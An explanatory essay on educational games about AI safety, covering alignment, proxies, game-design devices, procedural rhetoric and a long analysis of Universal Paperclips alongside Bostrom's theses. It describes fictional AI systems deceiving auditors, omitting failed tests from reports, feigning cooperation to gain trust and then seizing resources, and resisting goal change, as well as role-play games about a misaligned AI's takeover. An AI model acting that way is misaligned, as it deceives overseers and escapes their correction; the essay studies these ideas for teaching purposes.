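# Educational games about AI safety: what interactive fiction and choice-based games can teach about alignment and catastrophic risk

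## What are games about AI safety, and what do they try to teach?

Designers, researchers and campaigners make games about AI safety to explain why advanced artificial intelligence might be dangerous and what people could do about it. They have done so since about 2017, when *Universal Paperclips* came out. In that game, the player is an AI that makes paperclips. Many of these games are text games that run in a browser. Others are played at a table with cards, by a dozen people acting as governments.

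*AI Guardians* is a fairly typical text-based game. The AI ethicist Nell Watson is developing it with Studio Phanteke and EURAIO as a free visual novel, which tells its story in text over pictures. The player takes on eight roles in and around a fictional technology company called Happy Appcidents. One role, the Safety Wrangler, audits an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own rather than only answering questions) that has learned to deceive, and must decide when to shut it down. Real auditors would find that decision hard too, because they judge a system by its reports and its behaviour in tests, and a deceptive system can look fine on both. If they shut it down on a hunch, the company may lose something useful, but proof may come too late if they wait for it.

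### The problem behind the games

Researchers use the word "alignment" for the underlying problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Somebody who tells a digital assistant to clear their afternoon wants the meetings moved and the other people told, and an aligned assistant does that. A misaligned system pursues something else. For example, the owners of a video site may want to recommend films that people are glad they watched, but end up with a system that recommends whatever keeps people watching.

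This can happen without anyone programming in malice. Often the cause is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people really want. Schools use exam marks as a proxy for understanding, and a pupil who crams past papers can raise the mark without understanding much more. AI developers face the same problem when they train a chatbot on users' approval ratings, which are easier to collect than measures of usefulness but also go up when the chatbot flatters users. For the Safety Wrangler, the proxy is a clean audit.

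Most of these games, though, go beyond flattery to address catastrophic risk. This is the risk of harm on the scale of a whole society or of humanity, including extinction and permanent loss of human control. A pandemic is a familiar example. The argument that a chatbot's tendency to flatter could lead to catastrophe requires several more steps, and informed people disagree about whether those steps hold.

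Singh (2026), in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*, describes the worry that once an AI system is far more capable than its supervisors, they may no longer be able to evaluate its reasoning or notice when its behaviour departs from their intentions. If such systems could also build better versions of themselves, people might have very little time to correct a mistake. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, and that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence).

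Hubinger's number is a personal judgement, and others judge differently. That same month, reporters at *MIT Technology Review* answered subscribers' questions on the subject. According to Newsroom America's summary, they think AI has already killed and could do real harm, but is unlikely to wipe out humanity. The reporters are informed outsiders rather than AI researchers. Singh's own account also gives grounds for doubt. The runaway version of the argument depends on a system that can improve itself without human intervention, and Singh says no present system can.

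### Four seats

The games differ most in the role they give the player, which determines which part of the argument about AI safety the player experiences firsthand.

In some games about AI safety, the player is the AI. *Always On* casts the player as Leya, the AI assistant of a seven-year-old girl who tests Leya's abilities and boundaries for about 90 minutes, according to GamesXtreme's listing. The game is interactive fiction, a story told mainly in text whose course depends on what the reader types or selects. More specifically, it is a choice-based game, which advances when the player picks from options the author has written. Each choice changes a stored value, or state variable, that the game labels "alignment", and this value steers the story towards one of four major endings.

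In other games, the player trains or supervises the AI, as in the Safety Wrangler's route of *AI Guardians*. A cruder and funnier example is *AI Says*, a commercial game that the Swedish studio Duck Milk plans to launch on 3 November 2026. As Bannier describes it in *‘AI Says’ choose your words carefully*, the player guides an AI that moves a human test subject through a room with spikes and hydraulic hammers, which the player can see but the AI cannot. If the player tells the AI to walk forward without saying where to stop, the test subject can end up under a hammer. The game teaches how much an ordinary instruction leaves unstated. It teaches less about AIs with the wrong goals, because a better-worded order fixes the problem in *AI Says* but would not make an AI honest if it had learned to deceive its auditor.

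In some games, the player heads an AI company. In *AI CEO*, the player starts in 2025 with a company worth $1 billion, "Model Power" at 5% and "X-Risk" (short for existential risk) also at 5%, and tries to get to 2045. In *The Choice Before Us*, the player runs a small AI lab against a rival. It is an incremental game, or clicker game, in which the player buys upgrades that make numbers grow faster. The form suits the subject rather well, because the game is about being tempted by the same pleasure the player gets from watching a number climb.

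The last seat is that of a negotiator in a group, usually in a facilitated role-play, a live exercise in which people play governments or companies and a human facilitator decides what their actions cause. *AGI development role playing game*, a set of instructions posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes one such exercise about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at about human level across most tasks. Between 8 and 20 players split into four groups, each with secret goals, resources and weaknesses. They play five rounds, each representing three years. At the start of every round, one to three facilitators present five to eight scenarios that follow from the players' earlier actions. Players can therefore try things that no author foresaw, which a choice-based game can't allow, but the exercise depends heavily on the facilitators' judgement. The best-known such exercise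 is probably Intelligence Rising, which academics have been refining since 2019, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

Some games don't fit neatly into one of these roles. *AI Guardians* moves the player between several settings, including human resources and a classroom. In *2050*, a choice-based game subtitled *Who's in Control?*, the player is an ordinary citizen who has just graduated from a British institute for living alongside AI. The first choice is whether to accept a basic income in exchange for training AI models two hours a day, or to take a job in services, where machines without bodies still can't replace people. Who holds power once AI does most of the work is a fair question for a game about AI safety, and a player in the role of lab head might never encounter it.

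### Who makes them, and why

Many of the makers are hobbyists, and introductory AI safety courses often inspire games. *2050* credits a BlueDot AI safety course from June 2024 among its inspirations. The developer of *Codename Wildberry* (2024), which was then unfinished, was using the text-game tool Twine to turn scenarios from an online AI safety course into a story about the chief executive of an AI company. *Race to AGI* (Abecassis, 2024) describes a board game about competing American labs. The game won a prize for the best interactive project on an AI governance course. People who have just learned an argument are often good at explaining it because they remember what confused them. They are also likely to repeat the course's view of the problem, including its omissions.

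Nick Shapiro made *The Choice Before Us* partly because he had wanted to make an incremental game for a while, and a contest gave him the occasion. His post, *A browser game about AI safety*, says he also hoped readers could share the game with friends and family who have heard of alignment but don't see why it matters. "Sometimes a game gets through where an essay wouldn't," he wrote. He acknowledged that the game is not a simulation and that he made trade-offs to make it fun.

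Academics and policy researchers tend to design games for a smaller, more powerful audience. Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State designed *Intelligence Rising* so that decision-makers could stress-test their assumptions, according to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. RAND, the American policy research organisation, has run hundreds of simulations of crises that advanced AI might cause. Its *"Day After" AGI Games* are meant to prepare policymakers, company leaders and others to make decisions in such a crisis.

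Advocacy and education groups want to reach everybody else. In CivAI's voice game *We Need to Talk*, the player tries to talk AI characters into making the right decision. Unlike Watson and RAND, CivAI openly wants a reaction from players as well as understanding. It wants them to feel the present state of AI "at a gut level".

### Two contests from the Future of Life Institute

The largest prizes in this small field have come from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Two of its creative contests, held in 2024 and 2025, were open to games among other formats, and their rules show unusually clearly what a funder hopes to get from such work.

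The Future of Life Institute's contest *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024) accepted entries from 31 May to 31 August. Entrants had to help an audience answer what superintelligence is and how it might threaten humanity. The institute's newsletter, *Illustrating Superintelligence* (2024), described the contest's purpose as educating the public about serious risks. Nine judges scored more than 180 entries, giving the most weight to how effectively each conveyed the risks. They also scored scientific accuracy and plausibility, and accessibility and portability. Suzy Shepherd's short film *Writing Doom* won the $20,000 grand prize, and five other winners received $10,000 each.

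None of the paid winners was a game, but two games received honourable mentions, which carried no money. *Ctrl+Cmd*, by a seven-person team called Seven Sardines, is a management game about leading a technology company. Justin Liang, a judge who worked on compliance at Google, enjoyed it and found the interface easy, but nearly every technological advance seemed to lower the game's "benefit to humanity" score, which left him "confused about the causal relationship between risks and harms". That is a serious complaint about a game meant to explain why AI might be dangerous, because that relationship is what it needs to teach. Another judge, Beatrice Erkers, thought it rather time-consuming and a poor fit for people who don't usually play games. The other game, Jurgen Gravestein's *This Is Not A Game*, is a humorous quiz. Ben Cumming, the institute's communications director, liked its format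 but wanted more explanation after a correct answer, presumably because a player who guesses right would otherwise learn nothing.

Games did far better the second time, in the *Keep The Future Human Creative Contest*. It asked for digital work that engaged with *Keep The Future Human*, an essay by the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, that argues for blocking the development of AGI and superintelligence. Entries were due on 30 November 2025 and could take no more than 20 minutes to experience. The institute planned five grand prizes of $10,000, ten runner-up prizes of $5,000 and up to five special prizes of $2,500. According to Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025* (2025), the contest drew more than 300 entries and awarded over $100,000, including nine special prizes.

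Three of the five grand prizes went to games:

- *The AI After Tomorrow*, by Beatrice Malfa and Paolo Tognozzi, is a print-and-play board game in which two players cooperate to find four "Solutions" that contain an AGI before six "Consequences" occur.
- *The Alignment Game: Can You Keep the Future Human?*, by Radina Kraeva, makes the player an AI policy czar who takes seven decisions, on matters such as limits on computing power and legal liability, and arrives at one of six futures.
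- *The Choice Before Us* is Shapiro's incremental game.

The second contest had different criteria. Aguirre and his colleagues judged it themselves, on engagement with the essay and the contest's objectives, creative execution, and accessibility, including the entrant's plan for distributing the work. The objectives included getting people to think about the essay's ideas and motivating "action in the real world" to further them. Scientific accuracy was no longer a separate criterion. But the 2024 rules had justified accuracy partly on the ground that an unrealistic work is unlikely to motivate its audience to take the issue seriously, so the change is smaller than it looks. Both contests rewarded explaining the issue and motivating the audience, though the second gave more weight to motivation.

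This influences the games. In *The Choice Before Us* the player wins by building "Tool AI", limited systems that aid people rather than replace them. Shapiro openly connects this focus with the solutions in Aguirre's essay, which he tells readers to read. But a player who wins has seen the policy work in a world that someone sympathetic to it designed. The grand prize Aguirre gave the game shows that he liked it, but doesn't show what players learned.

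### Three aims

Whether a game succeeds depends on what it was for, and the makers above have at least three aims, which they often mix.

One is knowledge, where success means a learning outcome, a measured change in what a player knows, can explain or can do. *AI Guardians* leans toward teaching knowledge, with a glossary of more than 150 terms and an educator's guide with discussion prompts. RAND's exercises do too, to the extent that they give officials practice at making decisions. A teacher could test for a learning outcome by giving players a case that the game never mentioned, such as a hospital that rewards short waiting times, and asking them to find the proxy and explain how it might go wrong.

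Another aim is to change players' opinions. *AI safety the hypothetical video game*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a game that usually ends in doom, in the hope that players will then do something about the real risk. Surveys before and after play could detect a rise in concern, but they could not show that players had understood anything, since a player can come away frightened and still be unable to say what a proxy is. A player may also understand the argument for catastrophic risk and decide that it is weak, which a teacher could count as a success but a campaigner probably would not.

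The remaining aim is to recruit people to study AI safety, work in it or give it their time. Making a game about alignment may well draw someone further into the field than playing one does. For example, the *Keep The Future Human Creative Contest* was listed on an opportunities board for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has AI safety as one of its main causes. The listing put the contest under skill-building, career capital and increased engagement with the movement, which are benefits for the people who enter. To find out whether making games recruits more people than playing them, a researcher would have to follow makers and players for months and count course applications or jobs, while allowing for people who were already planning to join the field. A questionnaire at the end of a game, asking whether it was fun and whether AI now seems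 more worrying, can't measure this.

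## How does a game turn an argument into choices?

Choice-based games share the same few parts. The player reads a passage and clicks a link to open another. A passage is a block of text that can be anywhere from a sentence to a page long. State variables record what the player has done so far. A condition is an instruction that checks a state variable and shows or hides text depending on its value. An ending is a passage with no links out of it.

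Suppose the player runs safety testing at an AI company, and the sales director wants a model released on Friday, three days before the tests finish. If the player agrees, the game adds one to a variable called "skipped" and prints a paragraph in which the release goes well. More requests follow, and after the sixth, the game checks whether "skipped" has reached four. If it has, the player reads an engineer's resignation letter that a more careful player would never see.

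An author can build this in an afternoon with free tools. Twine shows the passages as boxes on a map, with arrows for the links, and it suits people who have never programmed. *To the Ends* (Nzeza, 2024) describes how a beginner who had about four months used Twine to make a game about a woman searching for her kidnapped sister. Ink, a scripting language from the British studio Inkle, lets authors write the story as plain text and mark the choices with symbols, which helps when there is a lot of text. Ren'Py is an engine for visual novels and handles character pictures, music and saved games. All three support variables and conditions, so the choice of tool matters less to the argument than how the story branches.

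### The arithmetic of branching

If a player makes ten yes-or-no choices and the paths never rejoin, the number of possible passages doubles with each choice, from one opening to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 endings. The game then has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,047 passages. At 100 words each, the author has to write about 205,000 words, of which somebody who plays once will read 1,100. An eleventh choice would roughly double the number of words to write.

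Most authors therefore let the paths rejoin. Each of the ten decision passages leads to one of two short consequences, and both lead to the next decision. A counter records the player's choices, and its final value determines which of three endings the player sees. This structure takes 10 + 20 + 3 = 33 passages, and a player reads 21 in one playthrough.

This smaller game still has 1,024 routes, but if the counter goes up by one for each concession, it can only finish on one of 11 values. Suppose the author gives a good ending for three concessions or fewer, a mixed ending for four to six, and a disaster for seven or more. Then 176 routes lead to the good ending, 672 to the mixed ending, and 176 to disaster.

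This design makes it easy to teach how small concessions accumulate. Players who reach the disaster can't blame it on a single choice, because each one looked defensible at the time and any six of them would have been survivable. This is hard to argue in an essay, where the reader sees all the concessions together and wonders how anyone could have been so foolish.

The same design hides real differences between paths. A player who gave way on the first seven requests gets the same ending as one who gave way on the last seven. The next decision also arrives whatever the player did before. If the player publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) at the second choice, nobody can undo it, and the remaining eight decisions ought to look very different. An author can add conditions to handle this, but each one brings the game closer to the 2,047 passages. It probably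 makes sense to save the few real branches for decisions that nobody can reverse.

Nzeza used a third shape. Most choices in *To the Ends* are between acting and not acting, and not acting usually ends the story. Ten choices built strictly this way would need only 21 passages: ten decisions, ten early endings and a final one. Nzeza treats how far a player gets as a sign of how far they would go, even against their morals, to save someone they love. That seems to infer too much, since a player may continue just to find out what happens next. A game about a reckless AI company would have the same problem, because players driven by curiosity could make the same choices as players driven by ambition.

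### Rules as arguments

In *The Rhetoric of Video Games*, the game designer and scholar Ian Bogost (2008) calls this way of arguing procedural rhetoric, which he defines as "the practice of using processes persuasively". He compares it to oratory, which persuades with speech, and visual rhetoric, which persuades with pictures. The designer's rules create what Bogost calls a possibility space, meaning everything the player can do within them. By exploring that space, the player discovers how the designer thinks some part of the world works.

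Bogost's gentlest example is *Animal Crossing*, a Nintendo game about living in a village of animals. The shopkeeper, Tom Nook, gives the player a house and a mortgage. A bigger house has room for more furniture, but the player soon fills it and needs more space, and each extension means a new loan. After the player makes a large repayment, Nook's shop gets bigger. Bogost's five-year-old son worked out the dilemma without any character explaining debt to him, when he had to choose between buying furniture and paying off the house.

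*The McDonald's Videogame*, by the Italian art collective Molleindustria, is much angrier in tone. The player manages the pastures, the slaughterhouse, a restaurant and the head office. To get more grazing land, the player has to bribe a governor or bulldoze rainforest, and when campaigners complain, the player can use lobbying to deal with them. Nobody succeeds for long without such methods, which is how Molleindustria argues that the fast-food business needs corruption.

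In the safety-testing game, the author argues through the consequences of each option. If refusing the sales director always loses money and agreeing does no visible harm before the sixth request, the author has claimed that caution is expensive and that harm comes with little warning. Even if the characters said the opposite throughout, it would hardly change the argument. This is useful for teaching because a sceptical player can name the rule they disagree with.

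Sicart, in *Against Procedurality* (2011), objects that this gives the designer too much credit and the player too little. If a game's meaning is in its rules, a player who takes away something else has played it wrongly, and playing means completing a message that somebody else composed. Players bring their own values and politics, and they bend or renegotiate the rules. Sicart also notes that designers who trust rules to convey meaning tend to explain them anyway. Rod Humble made *The Marriage* to express something about marriage through rules alone, then explained the rules and their meaning on the game's website. Sicart also complains that the theory has little empirical evidence.

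Some of the best evidence for Sicart's position comes from Bogost himself. In a chapter of *Persuasive Gaming in Context* (2021), he recalls that many players of *The McDonald's Videogame* finished it feeling sorry for the executives. Several of his students told him so. These are a teacher's anecdotes, but they concern his favourite kind of example. Anyone making a game about running an AI company should worry that players who spend an hour managing budgets might conclude that the people in charge should be judged less harshly.

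Bogost's defenders answer that he had already left room for this. Hawreliak, in *In Defense of Procedurality*, points to Bogost's idea of a procedural enthymeme. An enthymeme is an argument with one step left unsaid, which the listener supplies. In a game, the player supplies it by acting, and may well supply the wrong one. Another reply, *Sicart's 'Against Procedurality'*, suggests that Sicart really objects to preachy games, that pamphlets and films can be preachy in the same way, and that this is no reason to give up on arguing through rules.

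The two sides are closer than Sicart's title suggests. He accepts that studying the rules is useful, but asks that every such analysis be matched by one of how people play. That seems right for a teaching game. In the safety-testing game, players are supposed to supply the missing step themselves, "my small concessions added up". They could just as easily conclude that the sixth request was the one to refuse, or that the trick is to stop at three. A player who decides to stop at three has found the author's threshold and learned to stay under it, which is roughly what a company does when it treats a safety test as a formality. The author would only discover this by watching people play and asking them what they concluded.

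### Practising the idea itself

Rules also matter because they determine what the player spends time doing. Education researchers use the term "intrinsic integration" for a design in which the player must do the thing the game is meant to teach. The familiar alternative is an educational game that offers some fun as a reward for doing exercises.

Habgood and Ainsworth (2011), in *Motivating children to learn effectively*, compared intrinsic and extrinsic designs using *Zombie Division*, a mathematics game for children aged 7 to 11. In the intrinsic version, the player fights skeletons with numbers on their chests and defeats each one by choosing an attack that divides its number exactly. The extrinsic version kept the mathematics separate from the fighting, and there was also a control version. In the first study, 58 children played one of the three versions for two hours with their teacher's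 support, and those with the intrinsic version learned more. In the second, 16 children could choose freely between the intrinsic and extrinsic versions, and spent seven times longer on the intrinsic one.

The first result is the stronger evidence because everybody had the same amount of time, so the difference can't come from some children playing more. But division has right answers, and a child can practise it dozens of times in two hours. Judging whether to trust an AI system is a different sort of skill, so the effect may not be the same size.

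Authors can still use the principle as a check by asking what the player practises. In the safety-testing game, the player practises giving in to a sales director or standing up to one. They might learn something about commercial pressure, but they wouldn't learn how a model becomes misaligned, even if characters explained it to them. To teach the idea of a proxy, the author would have to let the player pick one. The player might reward a customer-service chatbot for closing complaints quickly, then read the transcripts and discover that it has been telling customers their problem is solved when it isn't. They would then pick another measure and see how that one fails.

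### What an author can claim with each device

Authors of interactive fiction have a stock of devices for making choices matter, and each suits a different kind of claim.

Delayed consequences work well for claims about causes. The engineer resigns several decisions after the release that prompted the resignation, so the player learns that something was going wrong while everything looked fine. But the resignation letter has to mention that Friday release. If players can't trace an effect to its cause, they will put it down to bad luck or the author's whim. This may be why Justin Liang was confused when he judged *Ctrl+Cmd*.

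Hidden variables are useful for making an argument about hidden motives. A game can store two numbers for an AI character, one for how well it does in tests and one for how it would behave if nobody were checking, and show the player only the first. This puts the player in the position of the Safety Wrangler in *AI Guardians*. Showing the second number during play would give the player information that no real auditor has, but the game can reveal it at the end, after the player has made their choices.

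Unreliable narration misleads the player as well as withholding information. For example, the AI could write the daily summaries the player relies on and leave out failed tests, which the player discovers thirty passages later in the raw log. This can show what it's like to depend on reports from a system that has a reason to distort them. The story needs to include clues, such as a total that doesn't add up, or the player will only feel that the author cheated.

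A forced choice makes the player trade one thing for another, such as releasing on time or finishing the tests. But the player can't tell an option the author left out from one that doesn't exist. Nzeza acknowledges that *To the Ends* rarely has a third option, partly because each one would have opened a new storyline and there wasn't time to write it. When a game about AI lets the player choose only between racing ahead and losing to a rival, the author may believe there is no other way, or may not have had time to write one.

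Some forced choices are fake. In the interactive film *Black Mirror: Bandersnatch*, the hero can develop his video game with a company or on his own, but only one answer moves the story forward. The other eventually returns the viewer to the same decision. Viewers can feel cheated by this, but an author could use the device honestly to make a claim about pressure, by having a company's investors repeat a question until the player says yes.

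A designer might add a countdown to show how haste makes people reckless, but it may not make players act recklessly. Nzeza reports that one group of researchers found that players of *Detroit: Become Human*, a game about androids seeking their freedom, were more likely to follow moral standards when short of time. Another group found that time pressure made no difference to people's answers in dilemmas like the trolley problem.

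Replay lets players test the effect of a single choice. If they repeat nine choices and change the tenth, any difference in the result comes from that choice, at least under the author's rules. But choices feel less serious when players can take them back. *Life is Strange* gives its heroine the power to rewind time, and Nzeza found that this power affected how much thought went into each decision.

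Claims about probability are the hardest for a game to make. Suppose an author thinks a reckless release leads to disaster one time in ten, and has the game draw a random number to decide. Nine out of ten players who choose the reckless release once will see no disaster, and about 35% of those who choose it ten times will never see one (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). If the author scripts the disaster instead, the game presents a 10% risk as a certainty. A better solution is to have the computer run the player's choices a hundred times at the end and report how many runs ended in disaster. This is easy to program, and it makes the author state the probability they believe in.

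### Showing a whole system

Each device so far has dealt with one claim at a time, but arguments about AI often involve many people and pressures that affect one another. *Designing for Ideological Flexibility* (Pitt, Youngblood and Haahr, 2025) argues for using interactive digital narrative, which includes interactive fiction, to help people understand such systems. A story organizes complicated information into causes and effects, and an interactive story also lets people try out decisions and see them from several sides.

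The game is based on the World Economic Forum's map of AI, an interactive diagram of linked issues. Earlier research had found that such maps can overwhelm people without guidance. In the game, the player mediates a company's dispute about AI between the chief executive, an employee and a customer. Each character has a parallel track, and the player can cross between tracks during a single playthrough, a structure that the interactive fiction writer Emily Short calls track switching. This suits a classroom where nobody has time to replay. It also takes little writing, since three tracks of ten passages each need only 30 passages, yet a player free to switch at every step could take 3¹⁰ = 59,049 different routes.

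Pitt and colleagues tried the game with 36 pupils aged 14 to 18 at a high school in Connecticut. Most reconsidered their first position, and many ended with a more moderate one. Pupils who consulted Dhwani, a colleague in the game who points out the relevant parts of the map, were much more likely to change their view. However, there was no control group, and pupils who ask for help may also be more inclined to change their minds. A moderate view also isn't necessarily better informed, since a pupil can move to the middle because all three characters seemed reasonable.

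Three viewpoints also don't show how the parts of a system affect each other. To model one company speeding up because its rival did, and the rival speeding up in response, the author needs variables that change one another between passages, as well as characters who can explain their thinking. These interactions can quickly become hard to manage. In his chapter for Raessens and de la Hera's collection, Bogost describes *Fatworld*, his game about nutrition, in which income, health care, food subsidies and political influence all interacted. He had recommended this kind of game for years, but by his account it "did terribly", partly because the budget and schedule didn't match the ambition. One feedback loop that players can follow is probably about the limit for a hobbyist writing a free text game over a few months.

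## What does a player learn by playing the AI?

*Universal Paperclips*, the best-known game about AI safety, runs on a single feedback loop in which clips earn money, money buys machines, and the machines make more clips. Frank Lantz, who directed New York University's Game Center, began it to teach himself JavaScript. He expected it to take a weekend, but it took nine months. He told Wired he thought it would be funny if, in a game about pushing up an arbitrary number, the player were an AI making paperclips. Within 11 days of its release in October 2017, 450,000 people had played it.

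The plot appeared earlier in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which resists every attempt to change that goal. Well-meaning programmers might create one by making a serious mistake in designing its goals. It would then turn the earth, and increasing amounts of space, into paperclip factories. *Paperclip Maximizer*, an entry in the wiki of the AI risk discussion forum LessWrong, says paperclips suit the story because nobody feels strongly about them, unlike curing cancer. In the same passage where he describes the paperclip scenario, Bostrom also finds it quite plausible that a superintelligence could serve humanity with no wish to rebel.

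### The two theses

The story rests on two claims that *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) sets out more carefully. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be, meaning a goal that it pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end. He allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system may be unable to hold complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

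Bostrom argues that a very intelligent system could still devote itself to making paperclips, although a common first reaction is that it would notice this is pointless. He uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who cares about his future pain like anyone else, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at planning. Similarly, even if there are moral truths that would move anyone who fully grasped them, a system might plan superbly and be unable to grasp them. This argument works partly because Bostrom defines intelligence so narrowly, but the narrow sense is the relevant one for somebody who wants to know what a system could do to them.

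The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will often pursue the same intermediate ones, because some things are useful for almost any goal. For example, people who want very different things all file tax returns, because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of whatever they want. The intermediate goals Bostrom lists for an AI are staying in existence, keeping its present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving its technology and acquiring resources. Even an AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources to keep checking that there really were 32, as long as it had no better use for those resources.

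This thesis has conditions that are easy to leave out when retelling it. An agent may not find it worthwhile to gather resources if it lacks the technology to do so with little effort, or if equally powerful rivals have already claimed them. The version in which an AI turns the whole earth into a factory assumes that nobody can stop it.

### From the first clip to the last

*Universal Paperclips* opens with a counter at zero and a button marked "Make Paperclip". Each click uses an inch of wire. The player sets a price, watches public demand and buys more wire with the proceeds. *The Ontology of Incremental Games* (Schmalzer, 2019) compares this stage to *Lemonade Stand*, a 1979 game about running a lemonade business. After a hundred clips the player can buy machines that make clips automatically, and after 2,000 they gain access to computing power. At that point a message about "Trust-Constrained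 Self-Modification" strongly hints that the business's manager isn't human.

The opening illustrates the orthogonality thesis, because an intelligent adult is soon applying that intelligence to the price of a paperclip. Instrumental convergence appears as the business grows. The player trades stocks, commissions a catchy jingle and adds processors, and would want to do all of these just as much if the game were about making staplers.

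The number of processors and the amount of memory the AI can use depend on how much its human supervisors trust it, so the player earns trust by doing good. The player can cure cancer and fix global warming. *2017*, an essay from a series on fifty years of text games, reports that world peace earns 12 points of trust and a cure for male baldness earns 20. These good deeds are also instrumental, and Bostrom thought it dangerous to rely on this kind of cooperation. An AI might cooperate with people only as long as this serves its goal, and change its behaviour at once if it expected to do better without them. The supervisors in the game have seen only benefits, so they have no reason to expect such a change.

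In PCGamesInsider.biz's *Going where no clicker game has gone before*, Lantz says he planned from the beginning for the AI to prove its loyalty with wonders, then abandon its keepers as soon as it could. The player carries out this betrayal by releasing the HypnoDrones, flying "brand ambassadors" that put all of Earth's resources at the AI's disposal. Figures for matter, wire and power then replace money and public demand on the screen. One screen lists 5.9 octillion grams of available matter, roughly the mass of the Earth. The game never shows what happened to the humans. Schmalzer takes this omission as part of the fiction, since the display contains only what the AI needs to make clips.

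This stage is about acquiring resources, but the disappearance of money may be the better lesson. The player spends a long time worrying about the bank balance and then never needs it again, which clearly shows that money was only an instrumental goal.

The game next introduces von Neumann probes, spacecraft that copy themselves. They also appear in Bostrom's paper, where a single successful launch could in time colonise much of the observable universe. The player decides how much to trust the probes. Those given more trust work better, but some of them succumb to "value drift" and turn against the player. One screen reproduced in *2017* shows 77.6 octillion descendants and 5.9 octillion lost to value drift, or about one in thirteen. Having to fight a war against copies that no longer care about paperclips shows the player why an AI would want to keep its goals intact. As a critic for Vice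 noticed, the player also becomes the supervisor, who must trust machines as the humans once trusted the AI.

After the drifters lose, their leader offers the player exile in a new world, which restarts the game with a small bonus. A player who refuses takes apart the drones, the factories and finally the AI's own memory for material, then clicks the original button until the last wire is gone. The game ends with about 30 septendecillion clips, a three followed by 55 zeroes. Self-preservation, like money earlier in the game, is useful only while it helps the AI make more clips, and by the end the AI can make more only by dismantling itself.

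### What players take from it

Lantz told PCGamesInsider.biz that he wanted the game to be "playable philosophy", giving people first-hand experience of pursuing an arbitrary goal with all their imagination and cleverness. He thinks games generally do this. Chess players try to trap a king only because the rules reward it, and some devote their lives to it.

The game is quite a good answer to anyone who says that no intelligent being would bother with something as pointless as making paperclips, since a player may spend a whole evening doing it. But people play because they enjoy it, and they stop when dinner is ready. Making paperclips is a temporary means to having fun, so it isn't a final goal in Bostrom's sense. The game gives players a feeling for what the orthogonality thesis means, but showing that a mind with such a final goal is possible takes a separate argument.

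Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has long warned about AI, told Wired that he lost some hours to an early version of the game. He praised the AI's strategy of building the HypnoDrones but holding them back until they are ready, and said the AI is too clever to need a drawn-out war with the humans. He also thought it was important for people to understand what it is like to be something "very, very, very not human".

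It is less clear whether the game achieves that. Schmalzer argues that it gets players to think like a computer, up to a point. He borrows the term "machine zone" from research on slot machines, where it means a trance in which gamblers lose track of their worries and even their bodies. The player of *Universal Paperclips* drifts into something similar while following the same rule as the AI. But the buttons, words and mouse clicks are there for the human, and a computer wouldn't need them to communicate with itself. In Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk*, the writer reports feeling less like the AI than like an amateur researcher who has lent it some processing power to rehearse an extinction.

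The trance could even teach the wrong thing. Stephen Omohundro, who wrote about these intermediate goals before Bostrom did, called them "drives". Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests an urge, and people file tax returns without feeling an urge to. A player who can't stop clicking does feel one, and may conclude that a dangerous AI would act compulsively. The AI in the thesis pursues intermediate goals because it calculates that they will help it achieve its final goal.

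The game also doesn't properly illustrate instrumental convergence, which is a claim about what different goals have in common, because the player only ever has one goal. Hypnotising humanity is useful in the game because Lantz wrote the rules that way, and a player who would rather stay on good terms with the supervisors can't progress. The difficulty of taking over also depends on how the game is balanced. Wired's reporter misallocated his resources, couldn't get enough memory to release the HypnoDrones and finally cheated, as Lantz had advised. To see the thesis illustrated, the player would have to start again as an AI that counts grains of sand, then as one that cures diseases, and notice that they were buying the same processors each time.

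Many critics have read the game as a satire of capitalism. One reviewer whom *2017* quotes compares the AI to financial markets, a distributed intelligence that nobody controls and that is absorbing the planet. When PCGamesInsider.biz asked Lantz whether the ending was the ultimate conclusion of consumerism, he agreed that such themes were present but said he wasn't trying to convey a specific message. The reading suits the first stage, in which the player corners a market, better than the later ones, which have no customers or profits. It also points to a different remedy, since somebody who blames greed will want better owners or stricter rules for companies, whereas the programmers in the thought experiment meant well and made a mistake.

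### A kinder goal and a group of schemers

A team built *LifeKeeper Diaries* at a hackathon to explain misaligned objectives to their mothers. The game gives each of 16 AI personalities the same goal, keeping one person alive, which most players would approve of. The player skips ahead by 1, 10 or 100 years and reads the AI's diary, generated by a language model, to learn what it has done in that time. Some of the AIs try to remove every risk and restrict their human's freedom more and more. The AIs also differ in how far ahead they look. One protects its human from moment to moment, while another tries to arrange the longest possible life.

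The player can see how much even a well-meant order leaves unspecified, but can do little except move time forward. One early user complained that the story went much the same way whichever personality was writing, and that the human was too abstract to care about. Another kept getting the game's error message, a contented entry about watching over a beloved human, and couldn't tell whether the game was broken or the AI was perfectly aligned.

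*The Treacherous Turn* (2023), a tabletop role-playing game, gives players far more freedom. They jointly play one misaligned AI, and a game master plays the humans who oppose it. The game's *Downloads* page describes the introductory scenario, *A Game Called Reality*, in which the players are a game-playing AGI in an unfamiliar type of game, with a score that depends on expressions of human happiness. As the title indicates, the unfamiliar game is reality. *AI takeover tabletop RPG The Treacherous Turn* describes a draft for playtesters in which the AI is in a nursing home and can observe a large world outside but can't reach it.

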